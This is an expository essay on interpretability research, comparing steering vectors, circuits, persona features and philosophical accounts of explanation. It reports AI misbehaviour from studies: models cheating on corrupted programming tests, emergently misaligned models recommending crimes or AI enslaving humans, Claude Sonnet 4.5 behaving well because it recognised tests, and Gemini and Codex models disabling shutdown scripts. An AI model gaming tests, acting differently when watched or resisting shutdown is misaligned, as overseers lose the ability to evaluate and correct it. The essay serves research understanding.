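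$$\text{adding: } h \leftarrow h + s\,v, \qquad \text{capping: } h \leftarrow h - \max(0,\ p - \tau)\,v$$

A negative $s$ suppresses the concept. With $s = -5$ and $\tau = 2$, the two methods treat a suspicious activation alike and a harmless one differently:

| Activation | Score | After adding −5v | After capping at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 7 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| (2, 0) | 1.2 | (−1, −4) | (2, 0) |

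Adding pushes the harmless activation far from anything in the examples, which could impair the model on other tasks, whereas capping leaves that activation unchanged. Researchers use the same method to find persona vectors, which are directions for character traits.

### How well steering works

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, tried both methods on Qwen3.5-27B. They gave it programming tasks with corrupted tests, which it could pass only by cheating, for instance by writing the expected wrong answers into its code. Without intervention, it cheated on 27% of these tasks and solved 75% of the intact versions. Capping lowered the cheating rate to 3% or less with no significant change in the solve rate. Adding a vector trained to make honest continuations more likely and cheating less likely worked best.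 With this vector, the model never cheated and solved 82% of the intact tasks.

A list of written principles in the prompt did almost as well, with a cheating rate of 2%, although Meek and colleagues expect prompts to lose their effect in long sessions. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that prompting steered two Gemma models better than every other method they tested. Directions like $v$ were among the best methods for detecting concepts. SAEs did poorly at both steering and detection, although *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the conclusion about steering.

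Steering works much better for some concepts than for others. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for a way to predict this in six models and 38 data sets. They divided the squared distance between the two averages by the total variance within the two groups:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert d \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_-)}$$

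This ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly steering shifted the models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In artificial data, where the researchers knew the concept's true direction, the ratio was high when $d$ pointed close to that direction. Steering may therefore fail when the difference between the averages also reflects other concepts. Bhattarai and Alhanai stress that these correlations do not show that better separation causes better steering.

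Good separation doesn't guarantee success either. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) examined the outputs of attention heads in three models. Texts that showed a concept reliably scored higher along some directions, yet adding those directions made the model show the concept less. In Olmo 3 7B, for example, adding a direction that detected short-sighted choices made the model less short-sighted. The researchers could predict which directions were inverted by looking at later attention heads. Reversing the sign of those directions improved an established steering method in 27 of 30 experiments. Like the brightness transistors in the 6502, a direction can be a good detector without showing what the system uses it for.

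### Why meteorologists can ignore molecules

Traditional weather models leave out molecules, but the equations they use for pressure, temperature and wind come from lower-level physics. In his talk *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, Zou gives a simpler example, the ideal gas law:

$$PV = nRT$$

Here $P$ is the pressure of a gas, $V$ its volume, $T$ its temperature, $n$ the amount of gas and $R$ a constant. The law predicts that halving the volume at a constant temperature will double the pressure, and using it doesn't require knowing where any molecule is. As Zou says, statistical mechanics protects this law, by showing that nearly all arrangements of the molecules give the same pressure. This lower-level theory also shows where the law fails, for example in a gas so dense that the size of the molecules matters.

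Nobody has derived a comparable law for the directions in a language model. The inverted directions surprised researchers because they had no theory to predict when reading a concept would also let them control it.

A record of accurate predictions can also justify trust in a high-level model, even without a derivation. Some newer weather models learn from past weather without using the physical equations, and forecasters can check them against the real weather every day. Representation engineers could build up a similar record. But a good record on ordinary days is weak evidence about the unprecedented events that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

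### Short explanations lose detail at every level

The argument from compression applies to high-level explanations as much as to circuits. A direction in the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, about one for every two million weights in the model. The direction is an average, so an unusual example has little influence on it. The blog post *Interpretability through two lenses* recommends looking for simple general principles in networks, as physicists do. A commenter on the post objected that a one-sentence rhyme can get past a leading model's safety training. An account that averages millions of weights into a single variable would miss such a failure, which developers need to prevent.

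Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that a short explanation would make a smaller model possible is also doubtful. The rule for the 6502's adder is very short, but the chip still needs its gates to add. Similarly, a researcher could explain how a model finds a state's capital without listing the capitals. Engineers understand a chip through many short explanations and need only a few at a time, so an explanation doesn't have to fit into a paragraph. The argument is more convincing against the hope that one short account could predict everything a model does.

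Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies to people who expect faithful explanations to become too complex to use. Potts argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up on understanding those. This is a good reason to keep trying, but it doesn't show that useful explanations exist, because full access to a system is not enough. Jonas and Kording could record and change every transistor in their simulated chip, and their methods still didn't reveal the adder.

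Potts concedes that interpretability has no clear success in safety. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, no one used circuits or activations to find or fix the problem, so the example counts against representation engineering as well as circuit analysis.

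### What understanding adds to a guarantee

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much an explanation loses as it gets shorter. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. Each model's head attended more to larger numbers and copied what it attended to. Raising a number by 1 multiplied the attention it received by about 3.4. Given 12, 50, 7 and 49, a model would attend to 50 about 3.4 times as much as to 49, and hardly at all to 12 or 7.

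The researchers then wrote 102 kinds of computer-assisted proof that set a minimum for a model's accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs. Someone who knows nothing about the mechanism has to run the model on every input. An explanation of the mechanism lets them check far fewer cases, but they have to assume the worst about anything it leaves out.

| What the proof does | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
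|---|---|---|
| Runs every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 141 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Separates the model's three computational paths | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also uses how attention depends on a number's size | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. This works because a model that is right on certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers, must also be right on the others. The guarantee covers every input, which partly answers the worry about rare cases. A steering direction has no such guarantee. Proofs of similar length tended to guarantee a higher accuracy when the researchers' simplified account matched the model more closely.

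The third proof supports Hendrycks and Hiscott, since the shorter account guarantees much less. Gross and colleagues also found that small errors quickly add up. They could approximate several of a model's matrices well individually, but they didn't know how the errors combined. They had to assume the worst combination, which made the guarantee useless even though the real error was small. They suspect that networks with many layers will often have this problem. Nobody knows whether such proofs can work for a large language model.

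### What models lose when they lose layers

Layers only add to the residual stream, so the stream can still reach the output when a layer is missing. Zou and colleagues argue that networks refine their representations gradually over many layers, and that the networks' robustness to missing layers is incompatible with a purely circuit-based account.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, tested which abilities survive when a model loses layers. They removed a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained what was left on the original models' answers. Llama 3.1 8B kept about 90% of its performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63.4% on tasks where it had to write out an answer. On school maths problems, its accuracy fell from 79.3% to 0.9% when it lost the layers, and retraining on problems of the same kind raised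 it to only 51.5%.

The researchers also removed single layers. Summarisation suffered little, but removing certain layers badly damaged maths or programming, sometimes while the text stayed fluent. Without some of its middle layers, Llama often failed at sums like (7 + 5) − 6, even when it had to produce only the first token of the answer. Without layer 23, a Qwen model made many more mistakes in matching brackets. A researcher who believes in circuits would expect particular skills to depend on particular layers in this way.

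A model that still works after losing a part may nonetheless work through circuits. Jonas and Kording could disable many single transistors in the 6502 without stopping any of their three games, although the processor is made of circuits. The model may have another way to produce the same result, or the test may not need the missing part.

### Does a direction explain behaviour or only control it?

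Zou and colleagues list four kinds of evidence that a pattern of activity matters: the pattern correlates with a concept, changing it changes the model's behaviour, removing it damages that behaviour, and putting it back restores the behaviour. Most of their experiments provide the first two kinds. All four together would show that the model depends on the pattern, but not how the model produces it or what later layers do with it.

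Meek and colleagues' results suggest that a vector can control a model's behavior without helping researchers understand it. They used a tool that translates a vector into the words it most resembles. For the direction they had calculated from averages, the words for hacking included "trick" and "disguise". The trained vector controlled the model best and stopped the cheating completely. But for that vector, the tool returned mostly digits on the honest side and unrelated words on the other, which explained almost nothing about why the model cheats.

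Different directions can also have the same effect. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a vector built from one set of questions also worked on other sets in Gemma 3 12B, although it pointed in a different direction from the vectors built from those sets. In Qwen3.5 9B, the vectors from different sets were moderately aligned but had no effect. Successful steering therefore doesn't prove that researchers have found the variable the model uses.

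A direction explains more when it also predicts behaviour that researchers did not use to find it. Meek and colleagues computed a direction from averages on programming tasks, then applied it while the model wrote short stories. Steering towards hacking made the characters lie more often when honesty would put them at a disadvantage, and steering away made them lie less often, though the effect was weaker. This suggests that cheating on tests and writing about liars have something in common inside the model, which the programming results alone could not have shown.

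To find out why a direction works, researchers have to examine the model's connections. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced a steering vector's effect through three models and found that 8 to 11% of the connections they examined were enough to reproduce 85% of it. The forum post *SAE vs. RepE* asks why the two approaches can't both be useful. Both were useful here, because the direction gave the researchers an effect to trace and the circuit showed how the model produced it.

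## The view that a model is best explained by its beliefs, goals and character

Steering Qwen towards cheating on programming tests also made the characters in its stories lie more often. One could say that the model had become less honest. This is a system-level account, which explains the behaviour of the whole model by its beliefs, goals or character, without mentioning its parts. The philosopher Daniel Dennett began to work out in the 1970s when such accounts make sense for machines.

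### Dennett's chess computer

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move and calls them stances.

| Stance | What the prediction relies on | What can make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | The state of every component and the laws of physics | A mistake about the components or the laws |
| Design | The program, assuming that the machine runs it correctly | A broken component |
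| Intentional | The computer's goal, what it knows about the game, and the assumption that it chooses well | A flaw in the program |

The physical stance would work in principle, but nobody could do the calculation. A programmer takes the design stance when predicting that the 6502 will add 3 and 6 correctly. For a chess program, even the design stance takes too much work. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so looking three moves ahead for both players gives about $35^6$, or 1.8 billion, lines of play. Real programs skip most of these, but still examine far more than a person could follow. From the intentional stance, someone who sees that the computer can safely capture a queen predicts at once that it will. Dennett claims that this is the only workable stance for the best chess programs, even for the people who wrote them.

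The shortcut depends on the computer playing well. Someone who plays worse than the computer can predict that it will win, but often not how. If it gives up its queen for nothing, its goal of winning doesn't explain why, and a programmer has to go back to the design stance to find the error.

A description of a machine's beliefs, goals or character can be useful even if it matches no single part of the machine. In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett recalls a programmer's complaint that a rival chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark helped predict the program's play, although no line of the program contained such a rule. The habit came from many other rules working together. If language models are similar, a model could be malicious without having a "malice" neuron.

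### Listing what a model believes and wants

Dennett's observer attributes beliefs and goals to a system from its behaviour. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using a model's weights and activations, as well as its behaviour, to work out its propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "it is hot outside", and an attitude is a relation to it, such as believing it, wanting it or supposing it for the sake of argument.

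A list of active features does not show what a model believes or wants. Features for "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the model represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition is not enough either, because a model that believes a war has started is very different from one that wants a war to start.

Chalmers's long-term goal is a "thought log", a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, part of it might read:

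| Type | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | I win this game |
| Judgement, 80% confident | If I move my queen to f8, I will win |
| Goal | I move my queen to f8 |
| Action | I move my queen to f8 |

A complete log would be infinitely long, since anyone who believes "Paris is in France" also believes "Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese", and so on. Chalmers would therefore record only the attitudes active at the time, or the most significant ones.

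Current methods fall well short of this. Researchers have edited a middle layer of a language model so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and advised visitors to fly there. A person with that belief would complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", but the edited model did not. Probes can read the position of the pieces from the internal activity of a network that plays the board game Othello, and changing that activity changes the network's moves to match. However, each probe tests only one proposition and has to be trained on examples labelled with the right answer, and nobody has comparable labels for a model's goals.

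SAEs don't need such labels, but they mostly find concepts. Researchers would still have to work out how a model combines "Australia" and "hot" into the claim that Australia is hot. A reasoning model's written chain of thought already consists of sentences, but these often misstate the model's reasons and leave many out. Chalmers expects the project to take decades.

Some philosophers object that a system without a mind can't believe or want anything. Chalmers avoids the dispute by using a weaker notion, on which even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. This notion is enough to predict a model's behavior, and it leaves open whether anything in the model resembles human belief.

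### Insecure code and malicious answers

An experiment published in early 2025 gave researchers a way to compare system-level accounts with explanations by neurons and features. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small data set, in this case 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. When they then asked the model eight selected questions about other subjects, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including some that recommended that AI enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

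According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training data contained secure code, or when the user in the data asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The model learned to write insecure code with or without the educational request, so the code alone cannot explain why only the version trained without that request became malicious.

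In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with bad advice in eight other subjects, from health to car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The researchers also used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. Rewarding o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers made it misaligned too. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model already had a representation of a villain, because a score is a single number and can't describe one.

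### Explanations by neurons and by features

Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in fine-tuned open models with the same neuron before fine-tuning. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. This helps explain how a few thousand examples can have such a wide effect, because fine-tuning only has to strengthen or redirect what is already there. Their audits for hidden behaviours relied on such comparisons. The work came out in November 2026, long after the effect was known, so it did not predict that training on bad code would make a model malicious.

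Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations and picked the 1,000 whose activity increased most after the model was fine-tuned on bad data. They then steered the model with each one and kept the ten that affected misalignment most. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding its direction to the ordinary GPT-4o's activations produced answers in the style of a comic villain, and subtracting it from those of the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm.

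Their explanation is that a model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of speaker, including malicious and sarcastic ones. These speakers are more likely to give bad advice, so strengthening the features that represent them helps the model fit the new data. But the same speakers also recommend crimes, so the model starts recommending crimes too.

Monitoring this feature gave an early warning of misalignment. In mixtures of good and bad data, it became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, before the model's answers showed any misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the main test for misalignment, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

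*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* partly reproduces the result in two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Features for villains and for gaslighting became more active after training on bad medical advice.

### Explanation by character

The system-level account is that the model took on a different character. A calculation shows why insecure code could have this effect while the educational version did not. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model's answers come from a helpful character with a probability of 99% and from a malicious one with a probability of 1%. The helpful character slips an unmentioned flaw into its code 10% of the time, and the malicious one does so 90% of the time. After $n$ examples of flawed code, the odds of the malicious character are

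$$\frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{helpful})} = \frac{0.01}{0.99} \times \left(\frac{0.9}{0.1}\right)^n$$

After three examples, the odds are about 7 to 1, or a probability of 88%. If a teacher has asked for flawed code to show a class, both characters would write it equally often, so the fraction in brackets is 1 and the odds don't change. Fine-tuning adjusts weights rather than doing this calculation, but it should push a model in the same direction because it strengthens whatever made the training examples more likely.

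If this account is right, a simple remedy is to give the model evidence of a good character. Wang and colleagues tested this by retraining the model trained on insecure code, this time on good answers. About 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, reduced it to 0.5%. Although its character had largely recovered, the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

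Another remedy changes what bad behaviour implies about the model. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat. It learned to cheat and also became misaligned in other ways. When they repeated the training with a line in the prompt that presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated almost whenever it could, but the other misalignment fell by 75 to 90%. No one would expect this drop from the cheating alone.

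### Persona vectors

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues combined a description of character with measurements inside the model. They gave a language model the name of a trait, such as "evil" or "sycophancy", and a short description, and it wrote instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. They then derived a persona vector for the trait from the activations these instructions produced in the model being studied.

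They used these vectors to track how fine-tuning changed two small open models. The further fine-tuning moved a model along a vector, the more strongly the model showed the corresponding trait afterwards, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. They could also estimate from the data, before training, which data sets would cause such a shift.

Their method of prevention was to add the "evil" vector while the model was training on the bad data. The vector already made the model's activations fit those examples, so training needed to change the weights less in that direction. After they removed the vector, the model was much less malicious than it would otherwise have been, and it had lost little of its general ability.

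### Did anyone predict the effect?

Explaining a model's malicious answers by a malicious character could be empty, since the answers may be the only evidence for the character. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett notes that one could say a lectern wants to stay where it is, but this adds nothing because anyone could already predict that it won't move. By this test, attributing a character to a model is useful only if it predicts something people did not already expect.

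Defenders of system-level accounts say that these accounts predicted a generalisation that the parts alone did not suggest, but the record doesn't support this for the original experiment. Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked other researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and the researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. Andreas had already set out the main idea in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), which argued that a model that predicts text also infers the beliefs and goals of whoever might have written it. But Andreas did not conclude that training on insecure code would make a model malicious.

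The account has done better since. It gives a reason to expect that an acceptable motive for the bad behaviour will prevent the wider damage, as happened with the changed prompt, and that training on good health advice will help a model corrupted by training on code. An explanation by persona features supports the second expectation equally well, so that result doesn't favour either explanation.

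"The model became evil" is also too coarse to predict how it will misbehave. In the OpenAI study, models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more absurd or satirical replies than those trained on subtly wrong ones. The features gave some indication of this difference, because one for sarcasm in fiction was more active in the first group. But no model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the effect of any one feature.

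### Human categories

We use "character" to describe people, who are fairly consistent from one situation to the next. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* argues that models have internal structures that justify talk of concepts and understanding, but that, unlike people, they run many dissimilar mechanisms in parallel. A model can have both a sophisticated mechanism and crude rules of thumb for the same task, so a belief or trait inferred from one kind of prompt may not hold for the next. Chalmers accepts that the psychology of AI may be quite unlike ours, and expects researchers to replace "belief" and "desire" with more precise categories, but would keep the principle that a system tends to do what it believes will achieve its goals. Without that principle, the words "belief" and "desire" would have no predictive value.

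A model's descriptions of itself are weak evidence of its character. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website from 2026, records Qwen3-8B's replies to "Who are you?" when each of its 442,368 neurons was pushed up and then down. In about 4% of the replies, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus when one neuron was pushed up. The pushes were extreme, since the added vector could be longer than the residual stream normally is at that layer. The site tested only this question, so it doesn't show that the model would behave like the thing it named. The emergently misaligned models better support explanations based on character, because their behaviour changed across dozens of unrelated questions.

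The label "persona feature" can also mislead. Chalmers points out that a model can be sycophantic without having a concept of sycophancy, and can have the concept without being sycophantic. The toxic persona feature is active when GPT-4o reads a villain's words, so its activity alone doesn't show that the model has taken on the role. Steering is better evidence because it changed how the model behaved.

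Researchers can also find personas because they look for them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) keeps the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most for each subject. The researchers then choose among these by hand, favouring those whose descriptions mention things like uncensored personas, deception or a mocking tone. Wang and colleagues' original result is less open to this objection, because they selected their ten features by the effect on behaviour and interpreted them afterwards.

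### A new character or a weakened one

At least two explanations fit the model's behaviour, so behaviour alone can't show which is right. Fine-tuning might have given the model a malicious character, or it might have eroded the safety training that kept its answers harmless, as the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests.

Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It already gave some harmful answers, with a score of 7%, but only in a few narrow areas. Training it on bad advice made it broadly misaligned, to much the same degree as the ordinary version, so the loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation. A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that features associated with a helpful assistant had also become less active, and that strengthening them again re-aligned the models. Researchers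 had to take measurements inside the model to show that each explanation was partly right.

Features do not replace a description of the model's character, however. Blocking the responsible features during fine-tuning reduces misalignment, but misalignment can return under prolonged training, apparently through other features or layers. Asking the model what it would do as ruler of the world might then reveal a change that monitoring only the blocked features could miss.

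## The view that the question decides the level

On a fifth view, no level is best in general, and the right one depends on what a person wants explained. For example, someone who asks a model what it would do as ruler of the world wants to know something different from someone who measures one of its features. Philosophers developed the case for this view using examples about wooden pegs and pigeons, and researchers have since applied it to neural networks in two ways.

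### Putnam's peg

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the best-known example in the 1970s. A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch on each side. A rigid cube that measures 15/16 of an inch on each side goes through the square hole but not the round one. Its face is too wide from corner to corner:

$$\tfrac{15}{16}\sqrt{2} \approx 1.33 \text{ inches}$$

In principle, someone could deduce the same result from the positions of all the atoms in the peg and the board. Putnam thought this deduction would be a terrible explanation, or none at all, because it buries the shape and rigidity under irrelevant detail. The explanation by shape also applies to pegs of any rigid material, and Putnam considered more general explanations objectively better.

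Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, replies that explaining too much is different from not explaining at all. Saying the peg doesn't fit because it is green is a mistake, since the colour has no effect. The atoms do have an effect, even if most people don't want to hear about them. Sober adds that scientists who study why smoking causes cancer look for the harmful ingredients in the smoke. The chemistry is still relevant even if these ingredients differ between cigarettes.

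Haug's *Abstraction, Multiple Realizability, and the Explanatory Value of Omitting Irrelevant Details* defends Putnam's conclusion without relying on generality. The explanation by shape requires only the side of the square, the diameter of the circle and the stiffness of the materials. A description of the atoms also requires the kinds of particles, the bonds between them and their angles. These extra details would be irrelevant to the fit even if only one material in the world could form a peg.

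Sober is right that the atoms explain something, but Putnam's example shows that the choice of question matters. A carpenter who wants to know which pegs will fit needs only a ruler. To explain why a peg swells in damp weather and sticks in the square hole, the carpenter has to know something about the structure of wood.

### Yablo's pigeon

Stephen Yablo made the idea more precise with the example of Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. According to *Proportionality* (2021), "it was scarlet" is too specific as a cause, because it leaves out that Sophie would have pecked at other shades of red.

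Yablo's *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* states the test in terms of "screening off". One possible cause screens off another if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second. A cause is proportional to its effect if it screens off every more detailed version of itself and none of the less detailed versions screens it off. On this test, an explanation should include the detail that makes a difference to the effect, and no more.

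| Possible cause | What would have happened otherwise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The target was scarlet | Sophie would have pecked at crimson too | Too specific |
| The target was red | Sophie would have pecked at any red, but not at blue | Proportional |
| The target was coloured | Sophie would not have pecked at blue | Too general |

For a pigeon trained to peck only at scarlet, "it was red" would be too general. The target is the same in both cases, so its colour alone doesn't determine the right amount of detail.

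The same test applies to Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer "Austin". "The text mentioned Dallas" is too specific as an explanation, because a text about Houston should lead to the same answer. "The text mentioned a place in Texas" is about right. But Haiku also had a shortcut that led directly from Dallas to Austin, and an explanation of that shortcut has to mention Dallas.

### Do the physical causes already do all the work?

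Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument was about the mind, but it challenges every higher-level cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* explains that most philosophers no longer believe in immaterial souls but still have to say how mental properties can affect the body. If the state of someone's brain is enough to make their arm move, their decision to move it seems to contribute nothing.

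Yablo illustrates the principle behind the argument with a boy in a Ray Bradbury novel who points and shouts as the town wakes up at dawn, and believes he is making it happen. The courthouse clock booms because its wheels turn, so the boy's gestures are irrelevant. By the same reasoning, the boy's decision to point would be irrelevant to the movement of his finger, because his brain state already guarantees it.

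Yablo answers that a decision and a brain state don't compete as causes in the way that a gesture and a clock wheel do. If an object is scarlet, Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red things, is guaranteed to peck at it. That doesn't make its redness irrelevant, because being red is part of being scarlet. Similarly, the decision is a more proportional cause than the brain state if the boy would still have pointed had the same decision involved slightly different brain activity.

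James Woodward's account of causation gives another answer, which is that one thing causes another if intervening on the first could change the second. Suppose a monkey intends to reach for fruit on its left. Many patterns of brain activity could carry that intention. Switching between them would not change the movement, but changing the intention to "reach right" would. The intention is therefore a cause, because someone who wants to control where the monkey reaches has to change it.

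A critic can object that nobody can change the intention without changing the brain, so the experiment can't show which of the two was the cause. Sober raises the same difficulty for the peg, whose shape can't change unless some of its atoms move. Woodward's defenders reply that an experimenter shouldn't have to hold fixed whatever makes up the thing being changed. The dispute continues, and *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* argues that proportionality doesn't help to defend higher-level causes.

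The exclusion argument doesn't favour any side in the dispute about neural networks. If it worked, it would rule out neurons as well as beliefs as causes, because the transistors in the graphics processor already determine every activation. It would also rule out the carry bit in the 6502's adder.

However, Woodward's example suggests a useful experiment. Calling the monkey's intention a cause is justified only if every brain state that counts as the same intention leads to the same movement. The California features that made Haiku answer "Sacramento" came from a single prompt, so the experiment would test whether California features from many other prompts have the same effect. If some of them didn't, the label "California" would leave out detail that affects the answer.

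### Using one level to check another

Vilas and colleagues want findings at each level to limit what researchers accept at the others, an idea they take from neuroscience. Researchers had long known which brain circuits take part in processing speech, but they understood much better what each circuit did after proposing the steps that the task requires. Even for a tiny worm, a complete map of the neurons and their connections did not explain the animal's behaviour, as He and colleagues point out.

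Vilas and colleagues use factual recall as an example. They define a fact as a subject, a relation and an attribute, such as France, capital and Paris. The task is to supply a missing attribute. They suggest an algorithm in which the model raises the scores of words associated with the subject, with the relation, and with both together, then adds up the scores and picks the word with the highest total. The building block could be a kind of memory in which one vector detects a pattern in the input and a paired vector outputs the associated information. Both MLP and attention layers can implement such a memory.

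Explanations at one level can be used to check those at another. Suppose two models both answer "Paris", but one adds separate scores for "France" and "capital", while the other responds only to the combination.

| Word | Score from "France" | Score from "capital" | Total in the first model | Total in the second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Lyon | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Rome | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

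A researcher can't tell the two algorithms apart from the answer alone and has to experiment on the parts. If the researcher blocks the effect of "capital", the first model should rate Paris and Lyon equally, at 2. The second should lose its preference for Paris and have no preference for Lyon either. The researcher uses the algorithms to choose this experiment, and the result rules one of them out. Vilas and colleagues also ask how likely a method would be to reveal that a proposed mechanism is absent, and suggest comparing the method's results with those from an untrained model.

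He and colleagues apply the same approach to deception. Researchers first have to define what counts as lying for an AI system and establish when the model lies. They can then ask how it represents the truth and the intention to deceive, and whether particular parts of the network carry these representations. He and colleagues noted in 2024 that most interpretability research had focused on the parts and neglected the definition. Without a definition, a researcher could find a circuit for playing a role or making honest mistakes and call it a deception circuit.

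Researchers can use this approach to reject explanations, but not to decide where to stop. Vilas and colleagues say that an explanation with gaps can still be useful, as long as it could become part of a more complete one. A team with limited time still needs a way to decide which gaps to fill.

### DeepMind's turn to proxy tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team chooses its level of explanation to suit a practical task. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that the team had given up its ambition to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now starts from a goal that would make future AI safer, such as stopping models from behaving differently when someone is testing them. Since nobody can study future models yet, the team chooses a proxy task, a measurable problem in today's models that stands in for the goal. It tries the simplest methods first, including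 changing the prompt, reading the model's chain of thought, probing and steering, and develops more complex methods only if these fail.

The team's main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did no better, despite years of work on them. The DeepMind team's own results with SAEs had also been disappointing.

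The vector behind the 8% figure might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case it could have caused the misalignment it seemed to reveal. The DeepMind team doesn't think this happened but says that researchers should check for it. Several other vectors stopped Sonnet from mentioning that it was in a test without leading it to blackmail anyone, so silence about the test didn't show that researchers had found the right vector.

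In another case, the simplest method was enough, and the researchers didn't have to trace a circuit. The DeepMind team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it could finish them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When the researchers added that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. But the explanation may not apply to other models, because the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.

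### Does this settle the dispute?

The principle of proportionality resolves some apparent disagreements about the right level, because both sides can be right if they are asking different questions. A company that wants to stop Qwen from cheating on programming tests may need only a direction in its activations, while a scientist who wants to know how the model comes to cheat has to trace how later layers use that direction.

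The principle gives people who ask the same question only a criterion for choosing the level of explanation. Researchers who ask why training on insecure code made GPT-4o malicious, for example, can cite features or a change of character. The better explanation is the one whose details make a difference to the behavior, and only experiments can show which details do. The question also has to specify the range of cases, because an explanation may not cover all of them. The explanation of how Chinchilla chose an answer letter was adequate only for the usual letters.

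There may also be no short description of the right cause at a lower level. Yablo borrows the philosopher W. V. Quine's example of a cat that wants to get onto a roof. Many different states of the cat's body would count as wanting this, and they share that goal, but no manageable anatomical description covers them all. If the activations that lead a model to cheat are similarly varied, "It wants a high score" could be the proportional explanation, even for someone who can measure every neuron.

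DeepMind's version of this view leaves more of the dispute open. The team describes steering Sonnet as using the model's internals to control it, with little understanding of what was happening inside. Choosing the simplest tool that works is sensible engineering, but it replaces the question of which level explains a network with that of which tool to use.

### Questions nobody has thought to ask

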